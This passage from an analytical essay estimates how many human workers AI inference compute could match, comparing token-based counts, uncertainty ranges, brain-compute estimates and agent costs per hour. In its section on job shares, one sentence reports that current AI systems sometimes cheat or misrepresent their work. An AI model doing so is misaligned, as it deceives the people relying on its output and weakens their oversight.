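| 2024 post, chip speed, 2030 | 3.5e13 | 4,200 to 48,000 | 1.5e17 to 1.7e18 | 20 to 750 million |
| Epoch AI, thinking speed | 1e11 to 6e11 | 30,000 | 3e15 to 1.8e16 | 80 million |
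| Epoch AI, finished tasks | 1e11 to 6e11 | 100,000 to 1 million | 1e16 to 6e17 | 2.4 to 24 million |

A large headcount doesn't imply a cheap worker. Epoch's combined estimate works out at about 1.8e17 FLOP per human-hour, five times Davidson's figure, yet its headcount is 23 times his. Four differences account for this:

| Input | Davidson | Epoch AI, combined | Effect on the count |
|---|---|---|---|
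| FLOP available per day | 2.6e23 | 1e25 | × 39 |
| FLOP per token | 1e12 | 5.3e11 | × 1.9 |
| Tokens per human-hour | 36,000 | 340,000 | ÷ 9.4 |
| Working day | Counts copies running at once | Counts eight-hour days | × 3 |

Most of the growth came from computing power that OpenAI bought between the two estimates. Readers therefore can't learn much about how efficiently AI does the work from a count published without its date and the size of the fleet.

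### Estimates from 2026

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the most prominent recent count. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The paper applies Epoch's method to AI researchers. OpenAI can generate on the order of 1e13 tokens a day, and a researcher's day of work takes 500,000 output tokens, so the company could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Varying the tokens per day of work by a factor of ten either way gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

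Chan and colleagues' token supply is about half of Epoch's, so their larger count comes entirely from assuming fewer tokens per worker. At 500,000 tokens a day, an hour of research takes 62,500 tokens, compared with 340,000 in Epoch's combined figure. The 500,000 is the average number of tokens that models generated on a benchmark of AI research tasks, in runs of up to eight hours. But a model that runs for eight hours doesn't necessarily produce what a researcher would in the same time. If it achieved half as much, a researcher's day would take a million tokens and the count would be 10 million. The bottom of their token range, 50,000 a day, also looks too low, because it is about the pace of Aschenbrenner's internal monologue.

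The supply of tokens has grown since Epoch's first estimate. At 100,000 to 1 million tokens per human-hour, Epoch AI's May 2026 figures for the world's GB200 and GB300 chips running K2.6 give the following numbers of workers:

| Input tokens per request | Output tokens per day | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1.7e15 | 220 million to 2.2 billion |
| 25,000 | 5.2e14 | 65 to 650 million |
| 128,000 | 4.3e13 | 5 to 54 million |

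These figures are worldwide, so they aren't directly comparable to a count for OpenAI. They use the same assumptions as the counts of workers per chip, and the last row is again too low for most agents.

### Adding up the uncertainties

If GPT-5 has 50 to 300 billion active parameters (a sixfold range) and needs 30,000 to 1 million tokens per human-hour (a 33-fold range), combining the two lowest values gives 3e15 FLOP per human-hour. Combining the two highest gives 6e17, 200 times as much. That range is too wide if the errors in the two inputs are independent, because both inputs are then unlikely to be at the same extreme at once.

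Logarithms make this easy to handle, because they turn multiplication into addition, and the variances of independent quantities add. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread.) If R₁ and R₂ are the ratios between the top and bottom of each 90% range, and each input follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the combined ratio R is given by

**(log R)² = (log R₁)² + (log R₂)²**

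For GPT-5, the steps are:

- Parameters: log 6 = 0.78, and its square is 0.61.
- Tokens: log 33.3 = 1.52, and its square is 2.32.
- The sum is 2.92, and its square root is 1.71.
- The combined ratio is 10^1.71, or about 51.

The central estimate is 4.2e16 FLOP per human-hour, with a 90% range from about 6e15 to 3e17. Tokens contribute four fifths of the variance (2.32 of 2.92).

Better data on tokens per human-hour would therefore help most. If OpenAI published GPT-5's exact size, the range would shrink only from 51-fold to 33-fold. Measuring tokens per human-hour to within a threefold range would shrink it from 51-fold to about eightfold, with the size still unknown. For the same reason, K2.6's headcount remains very uncertain even though Moonshot publishes the model's size.

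The number of workers also depends on the supply of computation. Epoch gives a sixfold range for utilisation and puts OpenAI's total stock at 800,000 to 1.4 million H100 equivalents, a 1.75-fold range. Including both widens the combined range to about 80-fold. The stock contributes under 2% of the variance, so counting chips more carefully would barely narrow the range.

Epoch's published interval is much wider, at 750-fold. To reach it with the other inputs unchanged, tokens per human-hour would have to span a factor of about 440. That is a wide span but perhaps not too wide, since METR's software tasks supply the upper part of the 33-fold range and tasks such as translation fall well below it. Epoch's interval seems better suited to a count meant to cover every task AI can do, and the 80-fold range to software work.

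The result is only as good as the ranges, though the arithmetic can make it look more reliable. Neither the 30,000 nor the 1 million is a true 90% limit, because one is a guess about human thought and the other is the top of what GPT-5 "typically" used.

### When model size and token use are linked

The variances add only if the two inputs are independent. If larger models tend to need fewer tokens for the same task, a high value for one goes with a low value for the other, and the errors partly cancel. The formula gains a term:

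**(log R)² = (log R₁)² + (log R₂)² + 2ρ × log R₁ × log R₂**

Here ρ is the correlation between the two logarithms, from −1 to 1.

| Correlation | Combined range |
|---|---|
| −1 | 5.6-fold |
| −0.5 | 21-fold |
| 0 | 51-fold |
| 0.5 | 107-fold |
| 1 | 200-fold |

A moderate negative correlation therefore more than halves the range, while a positive one of the same strength doubles it.

There is some evidence that model size and token use are negatively correlated. *RecreationWorld* (2026) tested computer-operating agents and reports that an average attempt took between 23 and 259 million input tokens, depending on the model and the operating system. GPT-6 Astra used fewer input and output tokens than Claude Opus 5 on every system, and its estimated cost was lower even though OpenAI charges more per token. If the higher price reflects a larger model, the larger model used fewer tokens. But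 price is a poor guide to size, the two companies' tokenizers differ, and this is a single pair of models. The correlation could also be positive, because a company that can afford a larger model may let it reason for longer.

Whether the correlation matters depends on how someone got the token count. METR measured GPT-5's tokens by running GPT-5. Those counts would stay the same if OpenAI revealed that the model is twice as large as expected, so the two errors are close to independent for that estimate. The correlation matters for a model that nobody has tested. For instance, an estimate that pairs K2.6's size with GPT-5's tokens is probably too low if smaller models need more text to do the same work, and a forecast that pairs a huge future model with today's token counts may be too high.

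### An eight-hour or a 24-hour day

A copy of a model that works at a person's pace and runs day and night does the work of three people on eight-hour days. The number of copies therefore has to be multiplied by three to get the equivalent number of workers, or by 4.2 if the workers take weekends off.

The factor of three applies only to estimates that don't already include it. Davidson's 300,000 is a number of tasks running at once, so it corresponds to 900,000 workers on eight-hour days. Epoch divided a full day's tokens by the tokens in an eight-hour working day, so its 7 million already includes the factor, and multiplying by three again would wrongly give 21 million.

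The 2024 post applies the factor at the end, multiplying its averages by three because AIs don't sleep, by four for the number of AGI projects and by two for chips that switch from training to inference. This raises 61 million to 1.5 billion. Davidson's longer report on AI takeoff also proposed a factor of two for better motivation and ten for faster thinking. The post rejects the first because early systems may waste effort in ways that people don't, and the second because dividing total computation by a human rate already accounts for speed.

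01.me's worldwide estimate mixes up the two kinds of day. The blog defines a digital employee as one that generates 100 tokens a second for 160 hours a month. It gets about 8 million employees from the industry's revenue and the price of 160 hours of tokens, and 6.8 million from the number of chips. It treats the similarity as a cross-check. But the second calculation divides the chips' output per second by 100, which counts streams that run all month. A 30-day month has 720 hours, so the same chips would support about 30 million employees under the blog's definition. The two results therefore differ by a factor of nearly four, and the blog's conclusion that the number of chips is the tightest limit no longer follows.

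The extra hours are useful only if there is work to fill them. Agents can write software or read documents overnight, but a model that answers office workers' questions will be busiest during their working hours. A fleet that serves only these workers for eight hours a day supports one worker per copy instead of three. Anyone making an estimate should state which case they assume rather than treat the difference as another uncertainty, because it is a choice about what to count.

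### The case against headline counts

The forum post *AI energy forecasts may be missing large-scale inference* derives electricity demand from scenarios about how much labour AI will match. One reader of the post argued that converting computation into workers probably misleads more than it helps, because people mostly skim headline numbers. "Seven million digital workers" sounds like seven million people who could lose their jobs, although no current model can do everything that most of those jobs involve.

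Epoch AI anticipated this in the essay. It wrote that OpenAI couldn't do the jobs of 7 million employees, and that people can do many tasks that current models can't, however much computation they use. Its count applies only to tasks that AI can already perform. Epoch argued that as models learn to do more, the calculation will describe real workers more directly, at least as a lower bound on AI's effect, because AI will also do things that no person can.

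The first part of the reply is right, but readers who miss the rest of the text can still miss the qualification. Epoch AI's subtitle for the essay also gives OpenAI "tens of millions of digital workers", several times the median in the text, though it adds that they could do only a narrow set of tasks.

A count of workers can be far from a count of jobs. Suppose that a model can do 60% of the hours in a certain job and none of the rest. Seven million workers' worth of output would then cover the suitable hours of 11.7 million people, without doing any one person's whole job. If only a million people hold that job, the model runs out of suitable work after matching 600,000 of them, and the rest of its capacity goes unused. The headcount is seven million in both cases, so it is much more informative when reported with the share of a job's hours that the model can complete.

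That share is still well below 100%, even in AI research. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI systems completed 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. They also note that current systems sometimes cheat or misrepresent their work, and that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers can finish in hours or days.

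Epoch's claim about a lower bound is weaker because it holds only if models do new tasks with about as much computation as the old ones. If the new tasks take ten times as many tokens per human-hour, the same chips will match fewer workers, even though the model has become more capable.

Davidson avoids the problem of partial jobs by counting workers only for a future AI that equals human experts, as do Chan and colleagues. That makes their counts easier to interpret, but the counts then depend on how much computation such an AI would need, which is uncertain. Chan and colleagues explicitly assume that it will cost about as much to run as today's systems. Davidson's takeoff report considers the opposite case, in which the first system able to do every task needs an enormous amount of computation for each worker it matches, so its developer's AI workforce starts out smaller than its human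 one.

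## Checking the result against the brain and against prices

Any error in the token count carries over into every estimate based on tokens, so it helps to have methods that don't count tokens. One treats a worker as equivalent to a human brain and estimates how much computation would be enough to do what the brain does. Another works backwards from what an hour of AI work costs. The brain method gives about 3.6e18 FLOP per human-hour, roughly 20 times the figure implied by Epoch AI's seven million workers. The best-known cost estimate falls between the two.

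### How Carlsmith reached 1e15

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) estimated how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task a human brain can. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, which wanted to forecast when advanced AI might arrive. His background is in philosophy, so he consulted more than 30 experts. He compared four methods and gave the most weight to one that starts from the brain's cells (see his shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, 2020).

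Neurons signal to each other with brief electrical pulses called spikes, which pass from cell to cell at junctions called synapses. Carlsmith multiplies the number of synapses by how often spikes reach them and by the arithmetic needed to model each arrival:

- 1e14 to 1e15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes a second = 1e13 to 1e15 arrivals a second
- 1e13 to 1e15 arrivals a second × 1 to 100 FLOP each = 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s

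One operation per arrival is enough for a simple model of a spike's effect on the next neuron, and allowing up to 100 leaves room for complications. The model also has to compute whether each neuron fires. At 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each of 1e11 neurons, this also takes 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, so including it at most doubles the total. Carlsmith is less sure about learning, but thinks it plausibly fits in the same range. He doubts that the brain's other signals, such as chemicals that diffuse between cells, would add much, because they tend to be slower, less precise or less common than spikes.

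Many older estimates use the same multiplication, so they don't independently confirm the approach. They range from about 1e12 to 1e17 and differ mainly in the number of synapses and the firing rate they assume.

Image-recognition networks provide a rough check on estimates of the brain's compute. EfficientNet-B2 uses about 1e9 FLOP per image, and people recognise about ten images a second, so matching that rate takes about 1e10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith assumes in his middle case that fully human-level recognition would take 100 times as much compute and would occupy 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s. He calls these assumptions "very made-up". A similar calculation from neural-network models of the retina gives 1e16 to 1e20 FLOP/s.

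The brain's energy use gives a looser upper bound. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, so even an ideal computer using the same power could perform only about 7e21 ordinary FLOP/s. Several experts were confident that matching the brain takes far less, though the bound isn't strict because the brain may not do anything like ordinary arithmetic. The fourth method, based on how fast the brain moves information around, produced figures from 1e14 FLOP/s or less up to 3e17 FLOP/s, but Carlsmith didn't check them.

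The central figure of 1e15 is a judgement. It is the midpoint of the range from 1e13 to 1e17 on a logarithmic scale, and also Carlsmith's median for one particular kind of brain model. He thinks 1e15 is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and sees a chance of under 10% that more than 1e21 is needed. He found the arguments that smaller amounts are enough more convincing than the arguments that larger amounts are necessary.

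Carlsmith cautions that 1e15 FLOP/s may be far above the minimum, because he estimates how much compute would be enough rather than the least that would do. His estimate also doesn't show that anyone can write or train the necessary software. Nor does it show that a chip rated at 1e15 FLOP/s could run that software, because he assumes that memory and bandwidth are adequate. This assumption matters because storing 1e14 synapses at 4 bits each would take 50 terabytes, a hundred times as much as K2.6's weights.

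### Lower and higher estimates

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that Carlsmith's count of spikes should stop at 1e14 a second. He regards 1e14 FLOP/s, which a single gaming graphics card could supply, as a very conservative upper bound for AGI. One reader accepted the spike count but objected that the operations are highly sparse and that such chips run neural circuits quite differently from brains. The objection has some force, because a chip that has to fetch a new weight for every operation or two spends most of its time waiting for data, as happens in decode for a single user.

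In a comment on the 2024 forum post about AGI populations, Byrnes called 1e14 a better guess than 1e15. But he noted that the post assumes AGI will be a language model and he doesn't, so his figure shouldn't be read as an estimate for a system like K2.6.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* gives a much higher estimate. According to a commenter's summary, it allows 1 million to 10 million FLOP each time a synapse fires, and gives only a 16% chance that computers will do enough computation for $25 an hour. At Carlsmith's firing rates, that is 1e19 to 1e22 FLOP/s, and the top of the range is above the energy ceiling. The commenter asked how this fits with experience of AI so far. Even at 1e19 FLOP/s, the 1e25 FLOP a day that OpenAI had for inference in 2025 would match only about 35 people working eight-hour days. That seems hard to reconcile with billions of ChatGPT messages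 a day, although the estimate is for AI that can do everything a person can.

### Why the brain method gives fewer workers

An hour has 3,600 seconds, so a brain at 1e15 FLOP/s performs 3.6e18 FLOP per human-hour. The last column shows how many people OpenAI's 1e25 FLOP a day would match if each person worked eight hours.

| Brain estimate | FLOP/s | FLOP per human-hour | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
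| Bottom of Carlsmith's main range | 1e13 | 3.6e16 | 35 million |
| Byrnes | 1e14 | 3.6e17 | 3.5 million |
| Carlsmith's central figure | 1e15 | 3.6e18 | 350,000 |
| Top of Carlsmith's main range | 1e17 | 3.6e20 | 3,500 |

Epoch AI made the same comparison and got around 100,000 workers from the brain method, which it described as "around 500×" fewer than its own estimate of 7 million. The ratio is actually 70, or 60 if the brain method's result is left unrounded at 116,000. A ratio of 500 would fit a headcount of 50 million, which is closer to the "tens of millions" in the essay's subtitle, so it may be left over from an earlier version.

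Even a factor of 60 overstates the gap, because the 116,000 brains run day and night, while Epoch's 7 million people work eight hours a day. With eight-hour days, the brain method gives about 350,000 workers, which reduces the gap to a factor of 20.

That gap is small compared with the uncertainty in either method. The two estimates would agree exactly if matching the brain took 5e13 FLOP/s, which is well inside Carlsmith's range and half of Byrnes's figure. The gap is wider for K2.6. If we count new tokens from finished tasks and include attention, K2.6 needs about 1e16 to 6e16 FLOP per human-hour, or 60 to 360 times less than the brain figure. The simplest case gives 1.9e15, about 1,900 times less than the brain figure.

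### What the gap can mean

A token-based result below the brain figure is consistent with Carlsmith's estimate, because he was looking for an amount of compute that would be enough. One of his example tasks is to read a description of a complex software problem and write code that solves it within an hour. At 1e15 FLOP/s, an hour of compute is 3.6e18 FLOP. Models now finish some hour-long programming tasks with much less, so his figure was more than enough for those.

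This doesn't mean his estimate for the brain was too high. Suppose a person takes three minutes to multiply two ten-digit numbers by hand. At 1e15 FLOP/s, the brain could perform 1.8e17 FLOP in that time, while a computer needs a few hundred operations at most. The difference is so large because the brain is badly suited to long multiplication. It may also be poorly suited to translation and routine programming, though to a lesser degree.

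The two methods also cover different work. Token counts exist only for tasks that models can finish, while Carlsmith's budget is meant to cover everything a brain can do. If the remaining tasks need a hundred times as many tokens per hour, a model that does a whole job will use about as much computation as the brain estimate, or more. Measured tokens are the better guide for an existing model on tasks it can finish. There are no token counts yet for a future system that can replace a person entirely, but the brain is an existing example of a system that can do the whole job.

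The brain's compute also covers what a person learns during the hour, whereas a model does most of its learning in training, which an inference estimate leaves out. By the 6ND rule, and assuming 15 trillion training tokens, Kimi K2.5 took about 2.9e24 FLOP to train. If the model did only a million human-hours of work in its lifetime, training would add 2.9e18 FLOP to each hour and nearly close the gap. Spread over a billion human-hours, it would add 2.9e15 FLOP to each, so training explains little of the gap for a widely used model.

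A gap in the other direction would be more informative. If a model needed 1e20 FLOP for an hour of work, and 3.6e18 FLOP is enough, then some method must exist that does the same work with about 1/28 of the computation, although people might not be able to find it.

### From chip-hours back to operations

Epoch AI estimates that an hour of suitable programming work costs $1 to $10 in GPT-5 tokens, compared with $50 to $100 for a software engineer. The dollar figure is useful for comparing AI with wages, but it can't test the token count, because Epoch calculated it by multiplying 100,000 to 1 million tokens by GPT-5's price of $10 per million.

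*Compute as People* starts from the cost of running agents. It treats $80 of model use as equivalent to 13 hours of expert labour, or about $6 an hour. It assumes that an H100 rented from Amazon costs twice that per hour, so it estimates that one human-hour is equivalent to half an H100-hour.

The 13-hour figure looks doubtful. The blog post draws on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which METR compared agents with human experts over eight hours. METR paid the experts $1,855 on average, and the post elsewhere cites a Google engineer's pay of $143.61 an hour. Dividing the first number by the second gives 12.9 hours, so the post probably converted the experts' pay into hours at a lower wage than they received. If the post had used the eight hours the experts had, the cost would be $10 an hour, or 0.83 H100-hours. Both calculations assume that an agent's run is worth as much as an expert's,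 which may not be true.

To convert chip-hours into FLOP:

**FLOP per human-hour = H100-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP/s × utilisation**

With the H100's 8-bit peak of 1.979e15 FLOP/s, that gives:

| Utilisation | At 0.5 H100-hours | At 0.83 H100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.8e17 | 3.0e17 |
| 12% | 4.3e17 | 7.1e17 |
| 30% | 1.1e18 | 1.8e18 |

Without the utilisation term, half an H100-hour comes to 3.6e18 FLOP, the same as Carlsmith's figure for matching the brain for an hour. This is a misleading coincidence, because his figure is for operations actually performed, and an H100 performs fewer than its peak rate implies. At 12% utilisation, matching the brain for an hour takes 4.2 H100-hours. At the $12 an hour that the post implies for an H100, that would cost about $50, the lower end of Epoch's range for an engineer's pay.

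At 12% utilisation, the post's half an H100-hour is about ten times the central GPT-5 estimate of 4.2e16 FLOP. Caching could explain most of the difference. The RE-Bench agents used about 29 million input tokens and 499,000 output tokens per run, and METR noted that proper caching could have made them much cheaper. By the 2N rule, K2.6 would need 2.4e17 FLOP per hour of the run if it processed all those tokens from scratch. With 95% of the input cached, it would process 244,000 new tokens an hour, just above the 80,000 to 230,000 from finished tasks, and would need 1.6e16 FLOP.

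### How much computation a dollar buys

The post treats the whole price of the tokens as chip rental. If half the price is the AI company's margin, the number of H100-hours should be halved. But Amazon's price of $12 an hour for an H100 also includes a margin. If the AI company could run one for $3 an hour, the same money would pay for four times as many hours. Together these corrections would double the estimate, but outsiders don't know the AI company's margin or its hourly cost well enough to say whether the estimate is too high or too low.

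The type of token matters as much as the margin. The table uses list prices from earlier sections and counts only the arithmetic on the weights.

| One dollar spent on | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 output, at $15 per million tokens | 1.4e16 |
| Kimi K3 fresh input, at $3 | 6.9e16 |
| Kimi K3 cached input, at $0.30 | Almost none |
| Kimi K2.6 output, at $4 | 1.6e16 |
| GPT-5 output, at $10 | 1e16 to 6e16 |
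| An H100 at $12 an hour and 12% utilisation | 7.1e16 |

K3 performs the same arithmetic on its weights for an output token as for a fresh input token, but Moonshot charges five times as much for output. Some of the difference probably reflects the time chips spend waiting for memory during decode. Caching also reduces the arithmetic by more than it reduces the bill. In the RE-Bench example, caching 95% of the input at a tenth of the price would cut the input bill about sevenfold, while the arithmetic on the weights would fall fifteenfold. Estimating a heavily cached agent's computation from its bill would therefore give too high a figure.

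A chip-hour isn't a fixed amount of computation either. A GB200 chip's 4-bit peak is five times the H100's 8-bit peak, and companies rarely disclose which chips serve a given model. Prices also fall quickly. *Compute as People* reports that the price of GPT-4-style inference fell from roughly $40 per million tokens to $0.10 in less than two years. A cost per human-hour is therefore nearly useless for estimating FLOP unless it comes with a date, a model and a breakdown of tokens.

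### What agents cost per hour of work

Ord collected hourly costs for several agents in December 2025, using a METR chart of performance against spending. He looked for each model's "sweet spot", the point where the model does an hour's worth of human work for the least money. The cost at that point ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer.

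Costs rose steeply beyond those points. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour by the time its performance levelled off. GPT-5's cost rose from about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks to $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3's reached $350 at its full time horizon of an hour and a half. Ord suspected that the OpenAI figures were several times too high, because METR had apparently estimated them from the costs of an older model, o1.

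For GPT-5, the later reanalysis of METR's data implies a cost of about $0.65 to $1.29 per human-hour in successful runs on tasks of one to two hours. Ord's figure of $120 is roughly 100 to 200 times as high. The true cost, including failed runs, is probably between the two estimates and closer to the lower one, because Ord's method overstates the cost of an hour's work.

The 2026 evidence also points to the low end. SemiAnalysis' examples of office work with Claude Opus 4.7 come to about $0.90 to $3.75 per human-hour. In Smékal's runs of K3, a dollar paid for roughly 1.6e16 to 2.1e16 FLOP of arithmetic on the weights. If that ratio held for Opus 4.7, a human-hour of office work would take 1.4e16 to 8e16 FLOP, which overlaps with the token-based range for K2.6 and is far below the brain figure. Anthropic may well have a larger margin than Moonshot, which would make the amount of computation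 smaller.

The token bill can also be a small part of what an employer pays. On Epoch's figures, paying an engineer to check the result for ten minutes costs $8 to $17, often more than the $1 to $10 of tokens for the whole hour of work. Estimating compute from the full cost of an AI-assisted job, instead of from the token bill, would therefore count the reviewer's wages as computation.
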